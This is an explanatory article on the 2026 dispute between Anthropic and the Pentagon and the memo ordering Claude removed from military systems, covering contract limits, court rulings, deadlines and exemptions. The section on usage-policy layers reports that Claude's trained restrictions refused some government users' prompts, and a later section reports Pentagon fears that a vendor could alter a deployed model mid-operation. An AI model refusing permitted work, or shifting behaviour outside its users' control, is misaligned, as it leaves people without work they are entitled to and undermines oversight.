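# The March 2026 Pentagon memo ordering Anthropic's AI out of military systems

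## How Claude entered military systems and why the contract talks failed

On 6 March 2026 Kirsten Davies, chief information officer of the US Department of Defense, signed a two-page memo that gave the American military 180 days to remove every Anthropic product from its systems. Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, an artificial intelligence company, in 2021. Its main product is Claude, a family of large language models. These programs learn patterns from vast amounts of text and can then answer questions, write code and, when connected to other software, carry out tasks with little supervision. Claude was then the only such model on the Pentagon's classified systems, and the military was using it in the war with Iran, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*.

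The memo arose from a dispute over contract terms. The Pentagon (the Department of Defense, which since September 2025 also calls itself the Department of War) wanted the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic accepted most uses but refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks its targets with no human involved.

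Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled largely for Anthropic on 27 August 2026 in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), and her opinion sets out the facts that neither side disputes. A month later, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for the Pentagon in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Its summary of the same history is much less flattering to the company.

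### Through partners onto classified networks

Claude reached the government through other companies' platforms. In June 2024 Anthropic put two of its models into Amazon's cloud marketplace for US intelligence agencies and into GovCloud, Amazon's cloud for government customers, according to its announcement *Expanding access to Claude for government*. That November the data-analysis company Palantir joined Anthropic and Amazon. Defense and intelligence agencies could then use Claude within Palantir's software for tasks such as processing large volumes of data and finding patterns in them, according to Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* (2024). The platform partners agreed to Anthropic's terms of use for this work, so the Pentagon was subject to conditions in other companies' contracts with Anthropic.

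In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models that Anthropic makes only for US national-security customers. Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025) made them public in June. Claude Gov is trained differently from the commercial product. It better understands intelligence and defense documents, languages that matter to security agencies, and cybersecurity data, and it "refuses less" when a user gives it classified material. Refusing secret documents is prudent for a commercial chatbot, but it would make the model useless to an intelligence analyst. Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025) cites a person familiar with the product who said the models could run in top secret environments.

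The district court found that the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, the Pentagon office that clears contractors for secret work, examined Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance. In June 2025, the Pentagon and the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, approved Claude for the most sensitive grades of unclassified data.

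Anthropic signed its first direct military agreement in July 2025, with the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. Anthropic described it as a two-year prototype agreement with a $200 million ceiling, under which its engineers would look for promising uses and build trial versions on Pentagon data. That description is more exact than "a $200 million contract," as press accounts often call it. Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's company xAI received similar agreements with the same ceiling, but Anthropic had a head start on classified networks through Palantir and Amazon.

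By February 2026 the military was using Claude for intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations. It had also used Claude, again through Palantir, during the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026). The Pentagon had come to dislike the company but kept negotiating because its models were "that good", as one defense official put it to Axios.

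### The usage policy and the two limits

A usage policy is the part of an AI developer's contract that lists what customers may not do with the model. Anthropic's commercial policy prohibits many uses, including designing weapons, exploiting software vulnerabilities and monitoring people without their consent.

The usage policy is one of three layers of protection on the commercial Claude. The other two are training, which shapes the model so that it tends to follow human values and refuses some requests, and monitoring systems, which can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. On Claude Gov, the monitor only gives each prompt a risk score. It cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. The district court found that, for military work, the usage policy is a purely contractual limit. Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing it and no direct view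 of what the Pentagon does with the model.

The D.C. Circuit emphasized the first layer, the restrictions built into the model. The judges wrote that Anthropic admits building these restrictions into Claude, and that they had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. In the best-documented case, in 2025, Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial model, and Anthropic worked with its partners to resolve the problem. The two courts' descriptions can both be true because they concern different layers. A trained model may well refuse a task, but the two limits that caused the negotiations to fail were in the contract, and on the district court's findings, deleting them would not have changed the software.

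Anthropic had been loosening its usage policy for government customers since 2024. The first exceptions let selected agencies use Claude for lawful analysis of foreign intelligence, such as uncovering sabotage campaigns or warning of military activity. Anthropic still banned disinformation, censorship, the design or use of weapons, and malicious cyber operations. By January 2026, the terms for Pentagon work also allowed offensive cyber operations and some kinds of intelligence collection. Mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare remained banned throughout, and by Anthropic's account, the Pentagon worked under those terms without complaint.

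On 26 February, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly gave the reasons for each limit. His case against autonomous weapons was mostly about engineering. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) called partly autonomous weapons vital to the defense of democracy and said fully autonomous ones might become critical too. But he argued that current models were not reliable enough and that a mistake could kill American soldiers or civilians. He said Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on making them more reliable and that the Pentagon had not accepted. In its lawsuit, the company added that it had never trained or tested Claude for such use. Because this objection rests mostly on reliability, the limit could lapse once the technology improves.

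On surveillance, Amodei objected to the law as well as to the model. US agencies can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may be harmless on its own, but a capable model can combine them into a picture of a person's whole life, and do so for millions of people. Amodei wrote that where this is legal, it is only because the law has not caught up. Anthropic also worried that Claude might gather more information about Americans than its user intended.

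The Pentagon replied that the uses Anthropic feared were already prohibited, CBS News reported. If so, the two limits would not have restricted the military any further, and Anthropic would have gained little by insisting on them. But the reply doesn't cover Amodei's example of purchased data. His complaint was that this practice is lawful, so a clause permitting every lawful use would permit it too.

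### Autumn 2025 to February 2026

The talks began over GenAI.mil, a secure but unclassified Pentagon network that gives service members access to commercial AI models. In the autumn of 2025, Anthropic was negotiating to put Claude on it, and the Pentagon told the company to drop its usage restrictions and accept a clause allowing the military and its contractors to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its remaining restrictions, but not the two limits. Later that year, according to Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), the Pentagon extended the demand to every existing and future deployment of Claude, including the classified work already under way.

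From 4 December, Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, negotiated mainly by email. The district court described the emails as respectful and substantive, with the two men exchanging draft contract language. Amodei based his arguments on how the models behave and said he was not questioning the Pentagon's expertise in running operations. Michael asked Anthropic to trust the Pentagon and its principle of lawful use. Amodei offered more than once to help the military move to another supplier if Anthropic turned out to be the wrong one.

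An exchange on 4 December, the first day of this correspondence, did lasting damage. Michael later stated under oath that Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting that day that the Pentagon could call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of the limits. In his March risk assessment, he described this as Anthropic wanting "an approval role in the operational decision chain". Judge Lin found no evidence that the company sought any control over operations beyond the usage policy itself, and treated the remark as an offer of flexibility. It may have been one, but an official who buys tools for war would understandably object to having to call the vendor for an exception.

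On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy memorandum that left much less room for compromise. In it he told the Pentagon's buyers to write standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days. He also called for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Appeals judges quoted that line in an April order, reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Michael and Amodei had until then been negotiating one supplier's terms, but an exception for Anthropic would now have been an exception to department policy. In a speech that month Hegseth announced that xAI's model, Grok, would join GenAI.mil and promised that the Pentagon's AI "will not be woke", as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. OpenAI followed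 with a version of ChatGPT in early February.

The dispute was also reaching the newspapers. Amodei published a long essay in January that called for hard lines against the abuse of AI inside democracies, and he discussed the subject with the *New York Times* on 12 February. Unnamed officials gave reporters the government's side. One said in mid-February that the Pentagon was close to cutting ties and would make sure Anthropic would "pay a price" for forcing its hand. The term "supply chain risk" also first entered the dispute at this time. It comes from procurement law, where it refers to the danger that someone will sabotage or subvert a system through its suppliers. Anthropic says no official had raised such a concern before.

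A second grievance concerned the Maduro raid. Pentagon officials claimed that Anthropic had questioned Palantir about Claude's use in the operation, which Amodei denied. The court papers seem to describe the same episode, though they name neither the operation nor the vendor. They say that an unnamed Anthropic executive made a comment to a software supplier, and that Michael took it as a challenge to the military's use of the model. Nobody has produced evidence that Anthropic tried to stop anything, and both sides agree that Amodei told the Pentagon the company had no objection. The D.C. Circuit still treated the episode as a real dispute over whether the contract barred using Claude in an ongoing operation, one that left the Pentagon unsure whether the model would perform when needed.

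### The ultimatum

Hegseth and Amodei met on 24 February. That morning, Klepper, Ott and Toropin (2026) noted in *Hegseth to meet with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* that Anthropic was the only one of its peers not supplying the new military network. Hegseth brought his deputy, Steve Feinberg, and Michael, as well as the under secretary for acquisition, the general counsel and his chief spokesman. Amodei brought Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy.

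Heck's account of the conversation is undisputed. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. He also said that the Pentagon had plenty of other vendors, who had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over it. He said nothing about the model being unsafe or open to tampering. At the end, he gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday, 27 February, to accept "all lawful uses".

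Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he might designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, anyone affiliated with the Pentagon, and other agencies. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the president compel companies to accept and prioritize contracts needed for national defense. The government used that law during the COVID-19 pandemic to speed up production of vaccines and ventilators. A senior official told Axios that the aim this time would be to make Anthropic adapt its model to the military's needs without any safeguards. It is doubtful that the law allows this. A defense consultant pointed out that Anthropic could argue in court that it was supplying custom software for sensitive government work, not the kind of commercial product whose delivery the act can speed up.

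Amodei refused the demand on 26 February, writing that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" accept it. He wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. He called the two threats "inherently contradictory" because one treated the company as a security risk and the other treated its product as essential to national security. The threats do contradict each other, but a negotiator can make both if he intends to carry out only one. Amodei repeated the offer of a smooth handover and said Claude would stay available on Anthropic's proposed terms for as long as the military needed it.

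### 27 February to 5 March

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump posted on Truth Social that Anthropic was a "radical left, woke company" trying to strong-arm the military. He ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology at once, though agencies already relying on it, including the Pentagon, would have six months to phase it out. He warned of civil and criminal consequences if the company was not helpful during that period.

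At 5:14 p.m., Hegseth posted on X that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and he accused the company of seeking "veto power" over military operations. Effective immediately, no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Read literally, that would have stopped an aircraft manufacturer from buying Claude for its payroll office. But the post also required Anthropic to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. Civilian agencies began switching Claude off that evening. Anthropic answered in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* that neither the Pentagon nor the White House had contacted it directly about the status of the negotiations.

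OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours. People still disagree about how closely its terms resemble Anthropic's. In an angry message to his staff, Amodei called the deal's safety arrangements "safety theater". The message leaked on 4 March, and he apologized for its tone the next day.

The talks continued after Michael completed a four-page memorandum on 2 March describing Anthropic as an unacceptable national security threat. On the morning of 4 March he emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, writing, "I think we are very close here." Judge Lin found the two documents hard to reconcile. They suggest that the wording was no longer the main obstacle by then, at least for Michael. Anthropic would not give up a supplier's right to set any limit beyond the law, a right Hegseth had ruled out in January and again in person to Amodei. Once the president and the secretary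 had denounced the company for claiming that right, Michael had little room to compromise.

Sources give different dates for the designation because it happened in steps:

| Date (2026) | Step |
|---|---|
| 27 February | Hegseth announces on X that he is directing a designation |
| 2 March | Michael completes the risk memorandum |
| 3 March | Hegseth signs the formal determination |
| 4 March | Anthropic receives notice, at 8:48 p.m. Eastern time, in letters dated 3 March |
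| 5 March | The designation becomes public; CBS News uses this date |

The announcement came four days before the finding itself, and the district court noted that the Pentagon had identified no supply chain risk from Anthropic before 2 March. The notice was also narrower than the post. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, read it as barring contractors from using Claude as a direct part of their Pentagon work, but not for anything else.

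Hegseth had sent two letters. One invoked 10 U.S.C. § 3252 (Section 3252), a defense procurement law, and the other invoked 41 U.S.C. § 4713 (Section 4713), part of a 2018 act on the security of federal purchasing. Anthropic challenged the Section 3252 designation in a federal district court in California and the Section 4713 designation in the D.C. Circuit, the only court that can review actions under that law.

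## What the March 2026 memo ordered, and its changing deadlines

Hegseth's letters of 3 March shut Anthropic out of purchases for sensitive systems, but Claude was already running on the Pentagon's classified networks. In her memo, "Removal of Anthropic, PBC Products in DoW Systems", Davies told the people in charge of those networks what to do about it. She addressed it to senior Pentagon leaders, the heads of the combatant commands (the joint headquarters that direct American military operations) and the directors of defense agencies and field activities, which do specialist work for the whole department. The title and addressees appear in General Atomics' *GA Supplier Notification Regarding Anthropic* (2026), in which the drone manufacturer passed the order on to its suppliers.

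The memo is dated Friday 6 March, and senior leaders received it the following Monday, CBS News reported. But Judge Lin writes in her August ruling, the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), that Davies sent it on 5 March. Reporters at both CBS News and Reuters saw the memo and gave its date as 6 March, so that is the safer date to count from.

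### The provisions

Davies based her order on a finding that Anthropic's AI presented "an unacceptable supply chain risk" in every Pentagon system and network. Every part of the department had 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all of its systems and networks, whether those handled secret targeting data or ordinary office work. Units also had to take the products off the lists and online marketplaces through which the Pentagon buys technology, so that nobody could order Claude again during the removal.

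Davies told officials to begin with systems that support critical missions, such as nuclear weapons and ballistic missile defense, as Alper reported in *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026). CBS News also lists cyber warfare among the examples. Davies alone could grant exemptions, and only for critical national security work with no viable alternative.

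Davies also gave contracting officers, the officials who can sign and change government contracts, 30 days to notify the companies they dealt with. Those companies then had to certify full compliance by day 180. The ban applied to all contracts with the defense industry, and contracting officers were to write it into current and future contracts. The ban was still much narrower than Hegseth's post on X, because companies could use Anthropic's products outside their Pentagon work.

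### The danger Davies described

Davies warned that adversaries "can exploit vulnerabilities" in the Pentagon's daily operations, with "potential catastrophic risks to the warfighter". Anthropic and the Pentagon had spent the winter arguing about the two limits, not the model's security.

Michael had warned of another danger in his risk memorandum of 2 March, that Anthropic itself might disable Claude or alter its behavior during a military operation. Davies's language is closer to Section 3252, which requires the threat to come from "an adversary". She may have chosen it for that reason, since a dispute over terms of use does not obviously fit the definition.

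The Pentagon later gave up much of its technical case against Claude. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, it conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model, meaning one whose inner workings its users cannot fully inspect. If all such models share the same weaknesses, replacing Claude with a competitor's model does little to reduce the danger Davies described. The Pentagon's remaining objection was that it did not trust Anthropic.

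### What a CIO memo can do

Davies's memo was an internal order, not a law or regulation, and it bound the Pentagon's own staff through the chain of command. It could apply to a private company only when a contracting officer changed that company's contract, or when a larger contractor passed the requirement down to its suppliers. General Atomics told its suppliers to review the memo and comply where needed, but added that its notice did not authorize them to depart from the terms of any existing order.

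Hegseth formally decided to exclude Anthropic in a determination dated 3 March. Judge Lin groups the memo with the papers "memorializing and operationalizing" that decision, which makes it the means of carrying out the designation. The government gave Anthropic these papers only after the company sued. Davies's office had helped bring about the decision. The chief information officer and the under secretary for acquisition had jointly recommended the designation to Hegseth, citing the chief information officer's risk analysis and attaching Michael's memorandum.

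Davies's memo went further than the designation it carried out, covering every system and network in the department. The government said in court that the Section 3252 designation excluded Anthropic from purchases involving national security systems, such as those for intelligence, command of forces or weapons.

Her ban on contractors' use was also broader than the designation. Government lawyers said the designation would not stop a contractor with an ordinary Claude license from using it to write software for a national security system, according to Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* (2026), a law firm's guide for contractors. The lawyers said the Pentagon could forbid that too, but not based on the Section 3252 designation. The broader parts of the memo therefore needed another legal basis, most likely the Pentagon's ordinary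 freedom to choose its own software and set terms for its contractors.

President Trump's post to all federal agencies was even broader, but he cited no statute. As of early April, Wiley noted, there were no government-wide instructions for carrying it out, and civilian agencies wrote their own. Davies's memo set the Pentagon's schedule for the president's six-month phase-out.

### Three deadlines

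Officials started the clock three times, and each start produced a different final date:

| Start of the period (2026) | Time allowed | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February: posts by Trump and Hegseth | Six months | 27 August |
| 6 March: the March memo | 180 days | 2 September |
| 2 April: the April memo | 180 days | 29 September |

The first two dates are close together because 180 days is almost exactly six months, and Davies began counting a week later. Her first deadline, 2 September, is six days too late if the six-month limit in Hegseth's post runs from the post itself. If the limit runs from his formal determination of 3 March, it ends on 3 September, one day after her deadline. The deadline of 29 September exceeds the limit on either count.

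The Hill gave 2 September as the deadline when it reported on the March memo. A later deadline, 29 September, became public only in the summer, when Breaking Defense published *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026). The outlet had obtained a second memo from Davies, stamped 2 April, which gave the department 180 days from its own date. An official website where companies reported their compliance confirmed the later deadline.

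### Why Davies issued a second memo

Breaking Defense found that the March and April memos have almost identical wording. The one key difference is that in April, Davies no longer called Anthropic "an unacceptable supply chain risk".

The likely explanation is a court order. On 26 March Judge Lin granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction, which suspends a disputed action during a case. The *Preliminary Injunction Order* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) barred the Pentagon from enforcing Hegseth's post or the Section 3252 designation, and from "issuing or maintaining any guidance" that implemented either of them. The March memo was such guidance. But Judge Lin added that the Pentagon did not have to use Anthropic's products and could move to other AI suppliers by lawful means. She delayed the order for seven days, so it took effect on 2 April, the date stamped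 on the second memo. The government appealed the same day.

Judge Lin had also required the government to report on its compliance by 6 April. According to MLex's *US says it's in compliance with injunction blocking Anthropic risk designation* (2026), the government's report listed a 2 April Pentagon memorandum to senior leadership among the steps it had taken. The report also said the Pentagon would "continue to transition from Anthropic to other AI providers". Neither MLex nor Breaking Defense connects the memorandum in the court filing with the one Breaking Defense obtained. They are very likely the same document, because the date matches and the missing phrase is the one that tied the order to the suspended designation. Without that phrase, the memo reads as a decision to change suppliers, which the injunction allowed.

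This would also explain the extra 27 days. If the Pentagon could no longer keep the March memo in place, it needed a new order, which would have a new starting date. Davies may also have welcomed the extra time, but there is no evidence that she issued the second memo to get it.

In *Anthropic Blacklisting Blocked, For Now*, Mayrell (2026) summarized the compliance report as describing a much fuller retreat across the government as a whole, which rescinded earlier guidance against Anthropic, restored access to its products and directed contractors to reinstate them. Civilian agencies did go further than the Pentagon. The General Services Administration, for example, withdrew its February announcement and brought Anthropic's models back (GSA, 2026). The Pentagon may well have rescinded the March memo on paper, but if so, it replaced the memo with nearly the same text, and the main practical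 change for a commander with Claude on a network was the date.

The Pentagon could have tried to keep the phrase "supply chain risk", because one of its two designations remained in force throughout the spring. Judge Lin's injunction suspended the first but did not cover the second, made under Section 4713, and on 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend that one. Dropping the phrase was the cautious choice, since an order without it was easier to defend before Judge Lin. Critics could argue that the Pentagon was still carrying out the suspended designation without naming it. The nearly identical text gives that criticism some force, although the injunction did allow a change of supplier.

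At least one company, General Atomics, also kept using the old wording after the March memo. In a notice to suppliers dated only April 2026, it repeated that Anthropic's products were "an unacceptable supply chain risk". Suppliers could not have learned from the notice that a court had suspended one of the two designations, or that Davies had removed the phrase from her order.

### From the Pentagon to the Air Force

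Each level of the military had to turn Davies's memo into instructions for the level below, which took up much of the 180 days. The Air Force issued its own order on 21 May. It was less than a page long and referred to "the recent directive from the DoW CIO". Breaking Defense found no explanation for why such a short document had taken so long.

The Air Force's order came 49 days after the April memo and 76 days after the March one. The injunction may explain part of the longer gap, because any instructions an Air Force official drafted in late March would have been based on a memo that a judge was about to block. It does not explain the seven weeks after 2 April. If the April memo kept the 30-day limit for notifying contractors, as its near-identical wording implies, that limit expired on 2 May, almost three weeks before the Air Force issued any order of its own.

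By 21 May the Air Force had 131 days left. The Air Force Research Laboratory sent its contractors a general notice seven weeks later, on 9 July, although some had heard earlier. The laboratory wanted them to finish by 1 September, which would leave it four weeks for paperwork before the department's deadline. A company that first learned of the requirement from this notice had 54 days to do what Davies had given the department 180 days to do.

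Other offices made different demands. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) told its clients in July that some asked contractors only to confirm whether they were using Claude, while others wanted a detailed written statement of compliance by a fixed date. This variation is unsurprising, since the two-page order left the details to each command and contracting office.

### The deadlines arrive

The president's original six months ran out on 27 August, the day Judge Lin issued her final ruling against the Section 3252 designation. The removal continued anyway. On 10 September Michael told reporters that the Pentagon had done about 90 percent of the work of moving its classified systems to other models and would finish by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He said Anthropic was still a supply chain risk because the D.C.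 Circuit had not blocked the other designation. By his estimate, the work would finish after the March memo's deadline of 2 September.

The D.C. Circuit upheld the Section 4713 designation on 25 September, four days before the last of the three deadlines. In early October, BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools.

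## Who could be exempted and on what conditions

Any unit that wanted to keep Claude after the deadline needed Davies's permission. Her March memo, quoted by CBS News, limited exemptions to "mission-critical activities directly supporting national security operations where no viable alternative exists". The unit also had to submit a comprehensive plan for reducing the risk. Alper reported for Reuters that Davies would grant exemptions only "in rare and extraordinary circumstances".

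### The six conditions

A request had to meet six conditions, and the quoted wording defines none of them:

| Condition | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| Rare and extraordinary circumstances | Whether a war is enough, or the unit's own situation must be unusual |
| A mission-critical activity | Whether the commander or the CIO's office decides what is critical |
| Direct support of national security operations | How far the work may be from the operation itself, as with training or logistics |
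| No viable alternative | Whether a slower or weaker substitute is viable, and whether human analysts count as one |
| A comprehensive risk mitigation plan | Which risks the plan must cover, and how far it must reduce them |
| Approval by the CIO alone | How long she may take, how long an exemption lasts, and whether a unit can appeal |

Only Davies could approve a request, so she also made the final decision on whether an alternative was viable, though a commander would know more about how well a rival model handled the work. Her office had helped recommend the designation, so she would be ruling on exceptions to a policy it had helped create.

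It is also unclear which danger the mitigation plan should address. Davies had warned about outside adversaries exploiting Claude's vulnerabilities, while Michael feared interference by Anthropic. Protecting against one could make the other worse. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that a deployed Claude model does not change and that Anthropic can only replace it with a new one. A unit could therefore guard against tampering by Anthropic by refusing new versions, but it would then keep any vulnerabilities in the old one.

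Only a Pentagon "component" (a service, command or agency) could request an exemption. A contractor that wanted one had to persuade its military customer to request it.

### Three cases

An intelligence cell that used Claude to sift reports during the Iran war, for example, did critical work that directly supported a campaign in progress. In March it could also have argued that it had no substitute for Claude. Claude was the only model on classified systems, though ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok were available on unclassified ones, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). A senior administration official conceded in Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026) that competing models "are just behind" in specialized government work. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reported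 that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in mid-March it would take more than a month just to start moving the Iran operations to another model.

But the cell needed an exemption only to continue past the deadline, and by then its case was much weaker. In May DW reported that the Pentagon would put new AI systems on its classified networks. Michael told a Politico security summit that the department had agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, according to MeriTalk. By September he was saying that all the work on Maven, Palantir's military data and targeting platform, had moved to other models months earlier, and that users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better", Vincent reported. Michael had an interest in praising the replacements, but a cell asking for an exemption that month would still have had to explain why a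 model that satisfied Maven's users could not do the cell's work.

An office that used Claude for paperwork would have failed the exemption test much earlier, because routine drafting is not mission-critical and the office could use other models on GenAI.mil. Losing Claude could still make such an office much less productive. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with a personal Claude subscription at home produced as much as four hours on government systems. The official blamed GenAI.mil's limits, such as having no way to build agents or connect a model to an inbox. Davies's rule did not allow exemptions for this kind of lost productivity.

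The hardest of the three cases is a program whose software contains open-source code from Anthropic, which anyone may copy and reuse. One example is the Model Context Protocol, a widely used way to connect AI models to other software. It is debatable whether such code is still an Anthropic "product" once a programmer has copied it. The Air Force Research Laboratory's notice covered all "products or services provided by Anthropic", wording that Breaking Defense called expansive, and a cautious contractor would probably count the code.

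If the code does count, even a program that supports a critical mission would have a viable alternative, because programmers can nearly always replace a piece of code given enough time and money. The difficulty is finding the code and removing it without breaking anything else. Davies's conditions were about whether a unit could do without Anthropic, so a program that only needed more time could meet every other condition and still fail the one about alternatives.

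### How earlier bans handled waivers

Congress dealt with that scheduling problem directly when it banned Chinese telecommunications equipment. Section 889 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019 barred agencies from buying certain equipment made by Huawei and several other Chinese companies. It also barred them from contracting with companies that used such equipment. The two prohibitions took effect in August 2019 and August 2020, and the act provided for two kinds of waiver:

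| | March memo | Section 889: agency head | Section 889: Director of National Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may ask | A Pentagon component | The company or other entity affected | Not specified |
| Main ground | Critical work with no viable alternative | A compelling need for more time | The national security interest |
| Time limit | None in the quoted wording | One waiver, ending at most two years after the ban takes effect | None in the act |
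| Notice to Congress | None in the quoted wording | Within 30 days of the entity's submission | None in the act |

To get a waiver from an agency head, a company had to list all the banned equipment in its supply chain and submit a plan for phasing it out. The agency then sent both to Congress. A company that was late could explain why and get a fixed extension. Davies's exemption was more like the one available from the Director of National Intelligence, which depends on a senior official's judgment and has no fixed end.

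The two systems also treated low-risk work differently. In August 2020 the Director gave the Pentagon a temporary waiver from Section 889 for purchases that posed a low risk to national security. The reasoning was that a supplier of ordinary goods with a Huawei router in its office was not much of a threat. Davies excluded low-risk work from exemptions and allowed them only for the most sensitive missions.

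Davies's memo was stricter in one respect than debarment, the penalty that formally bars a company from government contracts. Judge Lin quoted the ordinary rule, which forbids contractors to give a debarred company a subcontract worth more than $45,000 without a compelling reason. The rule exempts commercial off-the-shelf products. A software company debarred for fraud could therefore still sell a standard product to a contractor for use on a Pentagon job, which the memo barred Anthropic from doing.

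Congress did receive notice of the designation itself. Section 3252 required Hegseth to tell the relevant committees which less intrusive measures he had considered and why they would not work. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that he sent six identical letters containing no such discussion. Lawmakers therefore had little information for asking why some missions might keep Claude and others could not.

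### The expected flood of requests

Franklin Turner, a government contracts lawyer at McCarter & English, told Reuters in March that he expected "a flurry of waiver requests". He read the exemption as an admission that most vendors would struggle to certify that they had removed Anthropic from their whole supply chain, citing open-source code as an example. He was right about the difficulty, but the exemption was a poor remedy because vendors could not apply for it themselves, and difficulty in finding or removing code was not one of the grounds for granting it.

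No request for an exemption under Davies's process has become public, nor has any approval or refusal. Units would have made such requests inside the Pentagon, often about classified work, so there may have been some that outsiders never heard of. But there are reasons to expect few, since nobody needed an exemption before the deadline, and the April memo moved that deadline back by 27 days for everyone, with no mitigation plan required. The Pentagon was still using Claude in late April, on older contract terms and without the latest updates, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), but that use fell within the removal period.

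Some units also seem to have treated the matter as settled from the start. Colonel Arlon Smith, who directs the Marine Corps program Project Dynamis, said on 20 March that the Marines would not be using Claude in Maven, and cited the department's guidance (Rozouvan and Barton, 2026, *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*). Michael did not mention any unit that would stay on Claude when describing the nearly finished move in September.

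### Mythos and the National Security Agency

While the Pentagon was removing Claude, other parts of the government were adopting a new Anthropic model. On 7 April the company announced Mythos, which is exceptionally good at finding software weaknesses and working out how to exploit them. Anthropic offered it to selected partners for defensive work. Within weeks, according to news reports cited by the district court, NASA and the National Security Agency (NSA) had begun deploying it. The White House budget office was also preparing rules for wider use.

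Most of this was outside Davies's authority. NASA is a civilian agency, and MeriTalk explained that Anthropic could continue working with agencies outside the Pentagon after the split court rulings of 26 March and 8 April. In late April the White House was drafting guidance to let agencies get around the designation and adopt Mythos, according to Axios and Government Executive's *White House is drafting plans to permit federal Anthropic use* (2026). One of Axios' sources called it a way to "save face and bring em back in". It was unclear whether the plan would settle the Pentagon's own dispute. *Trump Admin Clears Anthropic's Mythos AI for 100+ US Orgs* (Park, 2026) describes a later decision to clear Mythos 5 for more than 100 companies and agencies, but that decision concerned limits on distributing a powerful model and did not exempt anyone from the Pentagon's ban.

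The NSA, which intercepts foreign communications, is part of the Defense Department, so the March memo, addressed to the directors of defense agencies among others, appears to cover it. But Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, approved the NSA's use of Mythos, according to a New York Times report summarized in The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA*. None of the published accounts of the approval mentions Davies.

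The reported reason for the approval would have fitted her fourth condition fairly well. Intelligence agencies, including the NSA, lacked enough of Nvidia's newest chips to run the current models from OpenAI and others on classified networks, while Mythos could run on older ones. The Next Web's *The US blacklisted Anthropic as a security threat* reports that the White House approved a $9 billion request for chips and data centers, subject to a vote in Congress, and began redirecting $800 million from other budgets in the meantime.

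SamSearch's *White House Approves Anthropic NSA AI Contract, Overriding Pentagon Concerns* calls the approval a "classified waiver" that overrode the designation. The other two accounts say only that Wiles approved or authorized the use, so SamSearch's wording is weak evidence of a formal waiver and no evidence of one under Davies's memo. Davies may have signed one in secret, but it seems more likely that the White House overruled the Pentagon, since a chief of staff acting for the president doesn't need a CIO's exemption process.

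The Decoder's summary says the contract, which the two sides were still finalizing, would bar the model from processing Americans' data and omit the "any lawful use" clause. Hegseth had ordered that clause into every Pentagon AI contract in January. If the report is right, an agency within his department was about to accept a restriction close to one of the two limits.

At the Politico summit, Michael said Anthropic was "not going to be a vendor to the Department of War" but called Mythos "sort of a different category" because the government was using it to find and patch its own vulnerabilities. That distinction works for a short security test but is harder to apply to a continuing contract with the NSA, which would make Anthropic a vendor to part of the department.

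### Can an unacceptable risk be acceptable for critical missions?

Ordinary office work could not qualify for an exemption, so the critical systems that Davies wanted cleared of Claude first were also the most likely to qualify. If Claude posed an unacceptable and potentially catastrophic risk in every Pentagon system, it is strange to let it remain only where a failure would do the most harm.

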